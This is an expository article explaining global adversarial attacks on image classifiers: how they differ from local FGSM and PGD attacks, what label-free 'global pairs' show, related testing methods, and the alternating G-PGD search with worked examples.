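# Global adversarial attacks on neural networks: searching the whole input space without human labels

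## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and local attacks

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for inputs that the network gets wrong. The classic attacks target image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An algorithm starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and alters its pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the network puts the picture in another class. Someone has to know beforehand what the picture shows to be able to tell that the new answer is wrong. A *global* adversarial attack needs no such picture, because it searches all possible inputs for a global pair, two nearly identical inputs that the network puts in different classes. Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed this kind of search in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* and called the older attacks, which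 start from a labelled image, *local*. Their algorithms use local attacks as components.

### What a classifier computes

A neural network receives a digital image as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The input space, written Ω, is the set of all inputs the network accepts, which here means every possible list of this kind. With 256 grey levels per pixel, Ω contains about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, nearly all of which look like static.

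Between the pixels and the answer lie several layers of arithmetic. A small network that Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained on pictures of clothing in the same 28-by-28 format has two layers of filters that respond to local patterns, 32 filters in the first and 64 in the second. A last layer turns the resulting 3,136 numbers into ten scores, one for each class. The scores can be any real numbers. A formula called softmax converts the scores z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

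pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for three classes into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class for an input x, written f(x), is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. The probabilities always sum to 1 across the listed classes, so the network assigns a class even to an image of static.

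Training usually measures how wrong the network is on an image with a known label y by the cross-entropy loss. For a softmax network, this is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, L = −log p_y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one per cent. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

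The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If images had two pixels, Ω would be a square and the boundary a line or curve across it. With 784 pixels the boundary is a 783-dimensional surface, but the two-pixel picture is still a good guide to it.

### The local attack problem

"Too small to notice" needs a measure of distance. Most of the work described here uses the l∞ norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest change to any one pixel, however many other pixels change as well. The perturbation limit ε is the largest distance at which two inputs count as close. All images within ε of a given image x form a box with x at its centre and sides of length 2ε. (Under the l₂ norm, ordinary straight-line distance, they would form a ball.)

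Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for measuring it this way. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes below that precision, even if they occur in every pixel at once. In practice researchers allow larger changes, up to 8/255 in the usual test on colour photographs. On MNIST, where each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 and noted that people read the altered digits easily.

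With these pieces Hu and colleagues state the local attack problem. Given an input x in Ω with label y, find an input x′ in Ω such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The predicted class changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore replace the second condition with a smoother aim and maximise the loss L(x′, y) over all x′ in the box. An attack can raise the loss a good deal and still fail, because a higher loss does not always make the prediction wrong. With ten classes, a loss above 2.3 guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class then has a probability below a tenth and some other class must have more. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a right prediction, and between these two values the prediction can be right or wrong.

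### FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD

The cheapest way to raise the loss is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Suppose a network classifies four-pixel images as A or B, and A's score leads B's by 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.4. For the image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), whose true class is A, the lead is 0.4, softmax gives A a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Darkening the first and third pixels reduces A's lead, as does brightening the second and fourth, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.1, the attack changes each pixel by only 0.1 and produces (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5). A's lead falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.4. Its probability drops to 0.40, the loss rises to 0.91, and the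 network now predicts B.

The four small changes in that example added up because they all moved the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is the main cause of adversarial examples. If a score depends on n pixels through weights of average size m, the attack can shift it by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels while the l∞ distance stays at ε. For 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 3.9, enough to overturn a two-class prediction made with up to 98% confidence. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, and this quick attack works on them too. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits,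 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

For a linear score the single step is the best possible attack. For a deep network the gradient at x describes the loss well only near x, and a full step of ε may overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each:

x′₀ = x,  x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₜ, y)))

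Clip moves any pixel value outside the box or the valid brightness range to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues call the whole procedure the basic iterative method, and Hu and colleagues call it iterative FGSM (IFGSM). In a test on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, the single-step method halved accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until the noise also ruined the pictures for people. The iterative method makes finer changes and reduced accuracy more than the single step for every ε below 48 on the 0–255 scale.

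Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same procedure from a random starting point inside the box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form standard. "Projection" is another word for the clipping. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.90 and ε = 0.1, so it can range from 0.80 to 1.00. The random start puts it at, say, 0.83. A step of 0.04 downwards would take it to 0.79, so the projection sets it back to 0.80. Random starts make it possible to repeat the attack from many places and keep the worst result.

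Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses, which suggests that repeating the attack helps little. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that the box could still contain a few isolated points with a far higher loss that every run missed.

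### Adversarial training

Once an attack is cheap, it can also supply training material. In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current network from each training image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with the original label attached. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and FGSM-altered digits in equal parts, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the aim as a problem with two levels, where θ stands for the weights and δ for the perturbation:

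minimise over θ the average, over labelled examples (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the local attack problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The accuracy of their MNIST network, trained only on clean digits, dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3. After adversarial training with PGD, the results were as follows:

| Test images | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), ε = 8/255 |
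|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Altered by FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Altered by the strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Ordinary training only requires a boundary that separates the training images. A simple boundary can do this while cutting through the corners of the boxes around the images, and the points in the cut-off corners are adversarial examples. Adversarial training pushes the boundary out of the boxes, which takes a more complex boundary and therefore a larger network. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every input.

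The procedure depends on every image in the box showing the same thing as the image at its centre. Goodfellow and colleagues state this assumption openly, and they copy the label from a nearby point instead of using a human labeller. This works only for small ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can give the right answer.

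### How researchers measure local robustness now

The basic measure has hardly changed since. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the share of a labelled dataset for which an attack finds a misclassified input within ε. This share is the attack rate of a local attack, and the network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly. Because the result depends heavily on ε, many researchers plot robust accuracy over a range of values. Durgule's protocol, which is typical of the smaller studies, uses PGD with 20 steps of ε/4, a random start and three restarts, and counts the worst result for each image.

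Larger comparisons use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks: two variants of PGD that set their own step size, one that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and one that uses no gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free attack because some defences stop PGD by making the gradients unhelpful, without removing the misclassified inputs. A RobustBench table from late 2020 lists four published defences with a robust accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10. In the same table, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the figure they reported.

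A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and sometimes the software is at fault. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. The same algorithm, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A developer using the second library would have thought the network much more robust than it was. Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even this narrow problem largely unsolved after a decade of work.

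### What a local evaluation leaves out

Even a proof that no image within ε of any test image changes class would cover only the test images and their immediate surroundings. Hu and colleagues object that the local problem requires a label for every starting point and examines only a small region around each.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the box of allowed perturbations around one image has sides of at most 0.2 in each of 784 dimensions, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. The boxes around all 10,000 test images together fill no more than 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. These fractions can exaggerate how much local testing misses, since almost everything outside the boxes is static that no user will ever submit. But practically every legible digit that anyone will write from now on also lies outside them, because it will differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in some pixel. Local testing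 covers these digits only by extrapolation, in the hope that the network treats new images like the sample it was tested on.

More test images would help with the digits, but they would have to be labelled, and labelling cannot help with images that aren't digits. A picture of static has no correct class among the ten, so y is undefined in the condition f(x′) ≠ y and a local attack cannot start there.

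## What a global pair is and what replaces the human label

The label enters the local attack problem in only one place, the condition f(x′) ≠ y. Hu and colleagues put a second prediction by the same network where the label stood. Given an input space Ω, a trained network f and a perturbation limit ε, the global attack problem is to find two inputs x₁ and x₂ in Ω such that

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε and f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂).

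Any two inputs that meet both conditions form a global pair. They don't have to look like digits, photographs or anything in the training data. To check a candidate pair, a program runs the network on both inputs, compares the predicted classes and measures the largest pixel difference. This works as well for two pictures of static as for two pictures of a 7, because the program doesn't use any information about what the images show.

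### Two inputs that both move

As in a local attack, the search maximises a loss:

maximise L(f(x₁), f(x₂)) over all x₁ and x₂ in Ω with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε

The algorithms of Hu and colleagues use the class predicted for one input as the label for the other, and the resulting loss is called the pair loss. With cross-entropy, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns at x₁ to the class it predicts at x₂. If the network predicts a 7 at x₂ and gives 7 a probability of only 2% at x₁, the pair loss is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9. Exchanging the two inputs usually gives a different number. If, in the same example, the network predicts a 1 at x₁ and gives 1 a probability of 30% at x₂, the loss in that direction is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.2.

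A local attack changes one input while keeping it within a set distance of a labelled test image. A global attack changes both inputs, which must stay close to each other but can be anywhere in Ω. On MNIST the search therefore adjusts 1,568 numbers, twice the 784 of a local attack, and it can end far from where it began.

Hu and colleagues suggest that, "loosely speaking", the maximum of the pair loss over the whole input space Ω can measure a network's global robustness, and that a network is vulnerable if this maximum exceeds a preset threshold. The same idea applies to networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle. These networks have no classes to compare, so a large enough loss counts as a failure. But nobody can search all of Ω, so the highest loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

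A *universal* perturbation, which is easily confused with a global pair, is a single change that fools a network on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their program goes through the photographs one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the network's prediction, the program adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the result back to the size limit. With no pixel changed by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale, the finished perturbation changed the VGG-F network's predictions on 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs. For the much deeper ResNet-152, the figure was 84.0%.

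| Search | Supplied in advance | What the search changes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local attack | A labelled image (x, y) | One input x′ within ε of x | f(x′) ≠ y |
| Universal perturbation | A collection of natural images | One small change v, shared by all the images | f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most of them |
| Global attack | Any starting pair, which may be static | Both x₁ and x₂ | f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂) |

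The search for a universal perturbation v also needs no labels, since it compares the network's prediction on x + v with its prediction on x. However, it uses only natural images, and v must change the prediction on most of them. The difference between the two inputs in a global pair only has to change the prediction at one point, which the attacker chooses.

### A classifier with one input

A network with 784 inputs is hard to picture, but a classifier with a single number x as its input is enough to show what the pair loss measures. Let it assign class 1 the probability

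p(class 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx))

and class 0 the rest. It predicts class 1 when x is above zero and class 0 when x is below, so the decision boundary lies at x = 0 for every positive k. The constant k sets how steeply the probability rises there. Let ε = 0.1. Any two inputs on opposite sides of zero and at most 0.1 apart are then a global pair.

The pair loss is largest when x₂ is just above zero, where the classifier predicts class 1, and x₁ is as far below x₂ as the limit allows, at almost −0.1. The probability of class 1 at x₁ is then close to 1/(1 + exp(0.1k)), so the loss is close to ln(1 + exp(0.1k)). Moving both inputs to the right brings x₁ nearer to zero and lowers the loss, while moving them to the left puts x₂ in class 0, so the two predictions agree. For a distance limit of ε, the largest pair loss therefore approaches ln(1 + exp(kε)) without exceeding it.

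| Steepness k | Largest pair loss | Confidence in class 0 at x₁ = −0.1 | Pair loss for the inputs −0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 55% | 0.74 |
| 15 | 1.70 | 82% | 1.14 |
| 200 | 20.0 | over 99.9999% | 10.0 |

All three classifiers have global pairs, as does every classifier that predicts more than one class, at least when its input space has no gaps. The pairs differ in severity. A global pair's loss can't be lower than 0.69, because any prediction with a lower loss matches the label, which here is the partner's class. With k = 2, the worst pair's loss is barely above this minimum. The probability of class 1 falls from 50% to 45% over a distance of 0.1, which is hardly a defect. With k = 200, it falls from 50% to about two in a billion over the same distance.

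In the worst pair, one input is on the boundary, where the classifier is undecided, and the other is 0.1 away. A high pair loss therefore shows that the network is confident at one input, but not necessarily at both. This limitation hardly matters for the steepest classifier, which predicts opposite classes at −0.05 and 0.05, each with a confidence above 99.99%.

### What a disagreement proves

If two inputs belong to the same class but the network predicts different classes for them, at least one prediction must be wrong, whatever the true class is. The disagreement alone does not show which prediction is wrong, or whether both are, so a developer who wants to correct the network still has to find out the true class.

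The same reasoning applies beyond images, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) states it in general form. If inputs that satisfy a relation P must have true answers that satisfy a relation Q, then a model whose answers break Q on such inputs is wrong on at least one of them. In the paper's example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the correct probabilities are. For a global pair, P is "at most ε apart" and Q is "in the same class".

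Hu and colleagues argue mainly that a robust network should be insensitive to small perturbations, so two nearby inputs should get the same or similar output. Every global pair shows that the network is sensitive at that spot. Concluding that the network also made a mistake there requires the same-class premise, that a change of at most ε never alters the true class. Adversarial training relies on the same premise.

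### When a small change alters the true class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the premise on MNIST by asking people. For each of 100 random test digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the digit within the limit ε. One researcher also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a class other than the original.

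| Alteration | Digits whose class changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| By program, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| By program, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 as the limit for adversarial training on MNIST. Even within that limit, the premise that a small change preserves an image's true class fails for a fifth of the digits if someone deliberately tries to break it. Tramèr and colleagues call an image an *invariance-based* adversarial example if its true class has changed but the network's prediction hasn't. They tested such images on a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, no change within ε = 0.4 could move its prediction away from the correct label. On the 50 digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the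 network's prediction would stay the same even when the image's true class had changed.

Robustness at too large an ε is therefore a fault, and adversarial training can produce it. On the successful alterations at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did, though the set of images was small. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) still reported no method that made a network better at one kind of adversarial example without making it worse at the other. Removing every global pair at ε = 0.4 between legible digits would produce a network that ignores the difference between some 3s and 5s.

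The limits in the experiments of Hu and colleagues are much smaller, at 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 limit is about 1.3/255, whereas the smallest perturbation that Tramèr and colleagues cite as reliably misleading people on that dataset is 25/255. At these limits, the premise looks safe for a clear test image, but a global attack doesn't have to stay near clear images. If someone turns a 3 into an 8 in ten equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any step, but people's answer has to change at one of them. The images before and after that step differ in their true class, or at least in whether they have one, so a network that gives them different labels may be correct.

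The one-input classifier is another example. If the true boundary between the classes lies at x = 0, the classifier with k = 200 classifies every input correctly but still has pairs with a loss near 20.

Replacing the largest pixel change with another measure of distance would guarantee the premise only if every image of a 3 were closer to all other 3s than to any image of another class, and likewise for the other digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With that distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new image, because the nearest example would always have the right class. A simple norm therefore can't guarantee the premise throughout Ω. A small ε makes it true in most places but leaves exceptions near the borders between classes.

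Static poses a different problem because it has no correct class among the ten digits. If a network puts two nearly identical pictures of static in classes 3 and 7, neither answer is more wrong than the other, so the pair shows only that the network is sensitive to small changes. Hu and colleagues added an eleventh class, "meaningless", and trained their networks to put random noise images in it. Both pictures then have a correct class, and a network that predicts 3 for one and 7 for the other has made two mistakes. (The theoretical framework of Tramèr and colleagues has a similar "garbage class" for images that people would refuse to label.) But the boundary of the extra class is unclear, because a digit can disappear gradually under noise and there is no agreed point at which it stops being a digit.

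### Errors that leave no pair

A global attack reports something only when two predictions differ, and plenty of wrong predictions never do. The possible cases are as follows:

| True classes of the two inputs | Predictions differ (a global pair) | Predictions agree (nothing to report) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | At least one prediction is wrong | Both are right or both are wrong |
| Different | Both may be right | At least one prediction is wrong |
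| Neither input has one | The network is sensitive here | The network is stable here |

A global attack can miss an error that a network makes consistently. If a network classifies every 7 with a crossbar as a 2, it gives the same wrong answer throughout a region of the input space. Neighbouring images inside the region get the same label, so global pairs occur only along its edge. A single labelled picture of a crossed 7 would expose the mistake. A global attack also misses invariance-based examples, because the network's prediction stays constant while the true class changes.

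Suppose the true boundary in the one-input classifier lies at 0.3, but the classifier still switches at 0, so it is wrong for every x between 0 and 0.3. The inputs 0.1 and 0.2 are both misclassified, but their predictions agree, so they don't form a global pair. The attack instead finds pairs on either side of zero, where both inputs belong to class 0 and the one on the right is misclassified. These pairs locate the misplaced boundary, but they don't show how far the errors extend or, without a label, on which side of zero they lie. A classifier that put every input in class 0 would have no global pairs.

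### Asking a second network

Other researchers had replaced human labels before 2019. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared several networks on the same input. If an image has a true class, that class is the same for every network, so when two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. This inference doesn't assume that small changes to an image preserve its class. Software engineers call this method *differential testing* and use it on compilers, databases and programs written by language models. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) applies the same inference to such programs. When implementations of one specification produce different outputs, at least one contains a bug.

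DeepXplore, the program of Pei and colleagues, starts from an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and alters the image x, following the gradient, to maximise

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c], with the sum over all networks k other than j,

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c and λ₁ sets the balance between the two terms. The altered image should keep the other networks in class c and push network j out of it. A further term rewards the program for activating neurons that no earlier test has activated, which makes the test images more varied. The changes don't have to be invisible, only realistic. The program may brighten or darken a whole picture, for example, or cover parts of it with black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens.

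In the main experiment, Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 starting inputs per network. DeepXplore found 1,073, 1,968 and 827 disagreements for the three MNIST networks, and between 1,969 and 1,996 for those trained on ImageNet photographs. In one case, a self-driving system correctly steered left on the original road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

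The method needs at least two networks for the same task, and it works poorly if they are too alike. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two small MNIST networks whose training sets differed by one image, but it needed 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000. The method also can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but universal perturbations give some reason to doubt this. A perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for one ImageNet network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the predictions of each of the five other networks they tried. Networks trained on the same photographs share weaknesses, even if they don't always give the same wrong answer.

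A global attack needs only the network under test, so it is clear which network has the problem. When two networks disagree, the fault may be in the one the tester wasn't interested in. However, a global attack relies on the premise that both inputs in a pair belong to the same class.

### Known relations between correct answers

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. This is *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that the tester has to state the relation only once, and a program can then generate any number of tests from it without being given any correct answers. In language tasks, a typical relation is that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a sentence is classified as positive or negative.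 *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a changed classification violates the relation even though nobody has verified either answer. Global pairs fit this pattern, with the relation that inputs at most ε apart should get the same class.

The approach has become more common with language models, for which labelled test data are scarce. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 relations to three models in about 560,000 tests, too many for people to check every answer by hand. A later tool, *LLMORPH* (2026), also implements 36 relations, out of a collection of 191.

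The chess experiment by Fluri and colleagues is the cleanest example of the method, because the rules of the game guarantee the relation. In a position without pawns or castling rights, the board's orientation makes no difference, so rotating or mirroring it should leave the evaluation unchanged. The researchers tested 200,000 random positions with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person and rates positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). The ratings differed between orientations by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Since the true value is the same for both boards, a gap of 0.5 means at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more.

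Deliberate search found more large gaps here too. With the engine at a stronger setting, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions. A genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions with the largest gaps, found them in 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the run. When failures are this rare, most random pairs agree, which is a reason to search by maximising a loss, as global attacks do.

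The relations are less secure outside chess. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the probability of future events. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and for the opposite event added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Its probabilities for different wordings of the same question were more than 0.2 apart in 12.5% of cases. The researchers had checked the rewordings by hand, but they concede that some may have described slightly different events. This check therefore relies on the same-class premise, with a paraphrase in place of a small pixel change. Instructing the model to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the 10.9% figure to 2.9%, while the 12.5% figure rose to 17.3%. A model that passes one check may do no better on another, and the same caution applies to a network trained to have fewer global pairs.

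Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) use both substitutes for labels to test image classifiers in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. They count a failure when a network's prediction for a generated image differs from its prediction for the original, or when two networks disagree about the generated image. The generated image and the original only have to be close in content, as judged by a learned model of images, so some pixels may differ by far more than ε. Duan and colleagues interpret disagreements more cautiously than earlier work, taking a changed prediction as evidence that the network's decision is too sensitive rather than as a definite error about what the image shows.

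## Searching with alternating gradient steps

Hu and colleagues raise the pair loss by moving one input at a time. They hold one input fixed and run an ordinary local attack on the other, using the fixed input's predicted class as the label. Then the two inputs swap roles. The search is called G-FGSM, G-IFGSM or G-PGD, depending on which local attack it uses, with G standing for "global".

### The algorithm step by step

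G-PGD needs a starting pair (x₁, x₂), the perturbation limit ε, a number of rounds N, and the number S and size a of the gradient steps in each local attack. In the experiments, the first starting image is either a test image or random noise, and the second is a copy of it with random changes of at most ε per pixel. The program starts with an empty list of results and repeats this round N times:

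1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel of x₁, then clip x₁ to the box of side 2ε around x₂.
2. Compute the gradient of the pair loss with respect to x₁, using the class predicted at x₂ as the label. Move every pixel of x₁ by a in the direction of the gradient's sign and clip to the box again. Do this S times.
3. Add random numbers to x₂ in the same way and clip it to the box around the new x₁.
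4. Take S gradient steps with x₂, using the class now predicted at x₁ as the label and clipping to the box around x₁ after each step.
5. Add the pair (x₁, x₂) to the results.

In a local attack, the box stays around the test image for the whole run. Here the box is centred on the other input, so it moves whenever that input is updated in its turn.

The last step saves the pair whether or not its two predictions differ. Each starting pair therefore yields N results, some of which may not be global pairs.

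G-IFGSM leaves out the random changes in steps 1 and 3. G-FGSM leaves them out too, and replaces the S small steps with a single step of size ε. With the settings that Hu and colleagues used, the three versions compare as follows:

| | Random changes | Gradient steps per turn | Farthest an input can move in a round | Gradients computed per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-FGSM | No | 1 of size ε | ε | 2 |
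| G-IFGSM | No | 30 of size ε/10 | 2ε | 60 |
| G-PGD | Yes | 30 of size ε/10 | 2ε | 60 |

Over 100 rounds, G-PGD computes 6,000 gradients for each starting pair, against 30 for a local PGD attack on one image.

### The walk to the boundary

The one-input classifier with k = 15 and ε = 0.1 shows how this search finds a boundary that a local attack can't reach. Both inputs start at 0.3, where the classifier predicts class 1 with 98.9% confidence. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses gradient steps of the full size ε, two steps per turn, and no random changes. The two classes tie at 0, and the example counts the tie as class 1.

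| Turn | Input held still | Allowed range | Move | Probability of class 1 after the move | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, x₁ | x₂ = 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 95.3% | 0.05 |
| Round 1, x₂ | x₁ = 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 81.8% | 0.20 |
| Round 2, x₁ | x₂ = 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| Round 2, x₂ | x₁ = 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 → −0.1 | 18.2% | 1.70 |

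The label is class 1 in all four turns, so each attack moves its input left, towards lower probabilities of class 1. After the fourth turn, the classifier predicts class 1 at 0.0 and class 0 at −0.1, so these two inputs form the global pair. (If the tie counted as class 0, the search would end at 0.0 and 0.1 with the same loss.) A local attack on the input 0.3 makes only the first move, to 0.2, and fails because the prediction there is still class 1.

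Further rounds don't change the pair. When x₁ is next updated, its label is class 0, because that is now the prediction at x₂. The attack therefore pushes x₁ to the right, away from the boundary, but the box around −0.1 ends at 0.0, so x₁ stays where it is. The attack on x₂ pushes it to the left, but the box around 0.0 ends at −0.1, so x₂ stays where it is too. A run of 100 rounds thus saves one failure followed by the same global pair 99 times. Images have more dimensions, so a pair of images can keep moving along the boundary after reaching it if the signs of the gradient change from place to place.

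G-FGSM finds a pair in the same example but needs four rounds, because it allows each input only one step of 0.1 per turn.

### How far the search can travel

While x₁ is being updated, x₂ stays fixed. Since x₁ starts within ε of x₂ and must end within ε of it, x₁ can move at most 2ε in any pixel. The same limit applies when x₂ is updated, so over N rounds neither input can move more than 2εN in any pixel. For 100 rounds, the limit is 200ε.

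The attack needs enough small steps to use this allowance. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps in their local attack to just cover the distance ε from the centre of the box to its edge. In a global attack, an input often starts at one edge and has to reach the opposite one, a distance of 2ε. Thirty steps of ε/10 add up to 3ε, which is enough.

The limit of 200ε equals 1 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.005), which is the whole range from black to white. On MNIST (ε = 0.1), it is twenty times the range, and five rounds can turn a black pixel white. All pixels can move this far at once, so 100 rounds allow enough movement to turn any image into any other. G-FGSM moves half as far, so it can cover only half of the pixel range on CIFAR-10.

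Most searches will use much less of this allowance, because a pixel advances by 2ε per round only while its gradient keeps the same sign. The pair in the example stopped moving after two rounds.

### Why the label has to be a class

For a softmax network, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. The program then backpropagates this difference through the network to get the gradient for each pixel. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on voting papers, uses the p − y formula to trace failed attacks.

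At the start of the walk, p is (0.011, 0.989) and y is (0, 1), which gives a difference of (0.011, −0.011). The difference is small, but the attack uses only the sign and takes a full step. The two inputs can even be identical at the start.

Hu and colleagues write the pair loss as L(f(x₁), f(x₂)), and a programmer could easily take both arguments to be lists of probabilities, with y as the softmax output at x₂. In that case, if the inputs are identical, p − y is exactly zero and neither input moves. Two earlier methods for training smoother networks ran into this problem because they compare the network's full output at an image with its output nearby. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which uses the network's own output as a "virtual" label for unlabelled images, computes the gradient at a small random displacement because the difference between the two outputs is smallest at zero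 perturbation, where the gradient always vanishes. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) starts its attack from a copy of the image with Gaussian noise of scale 0.001 for the same reason.

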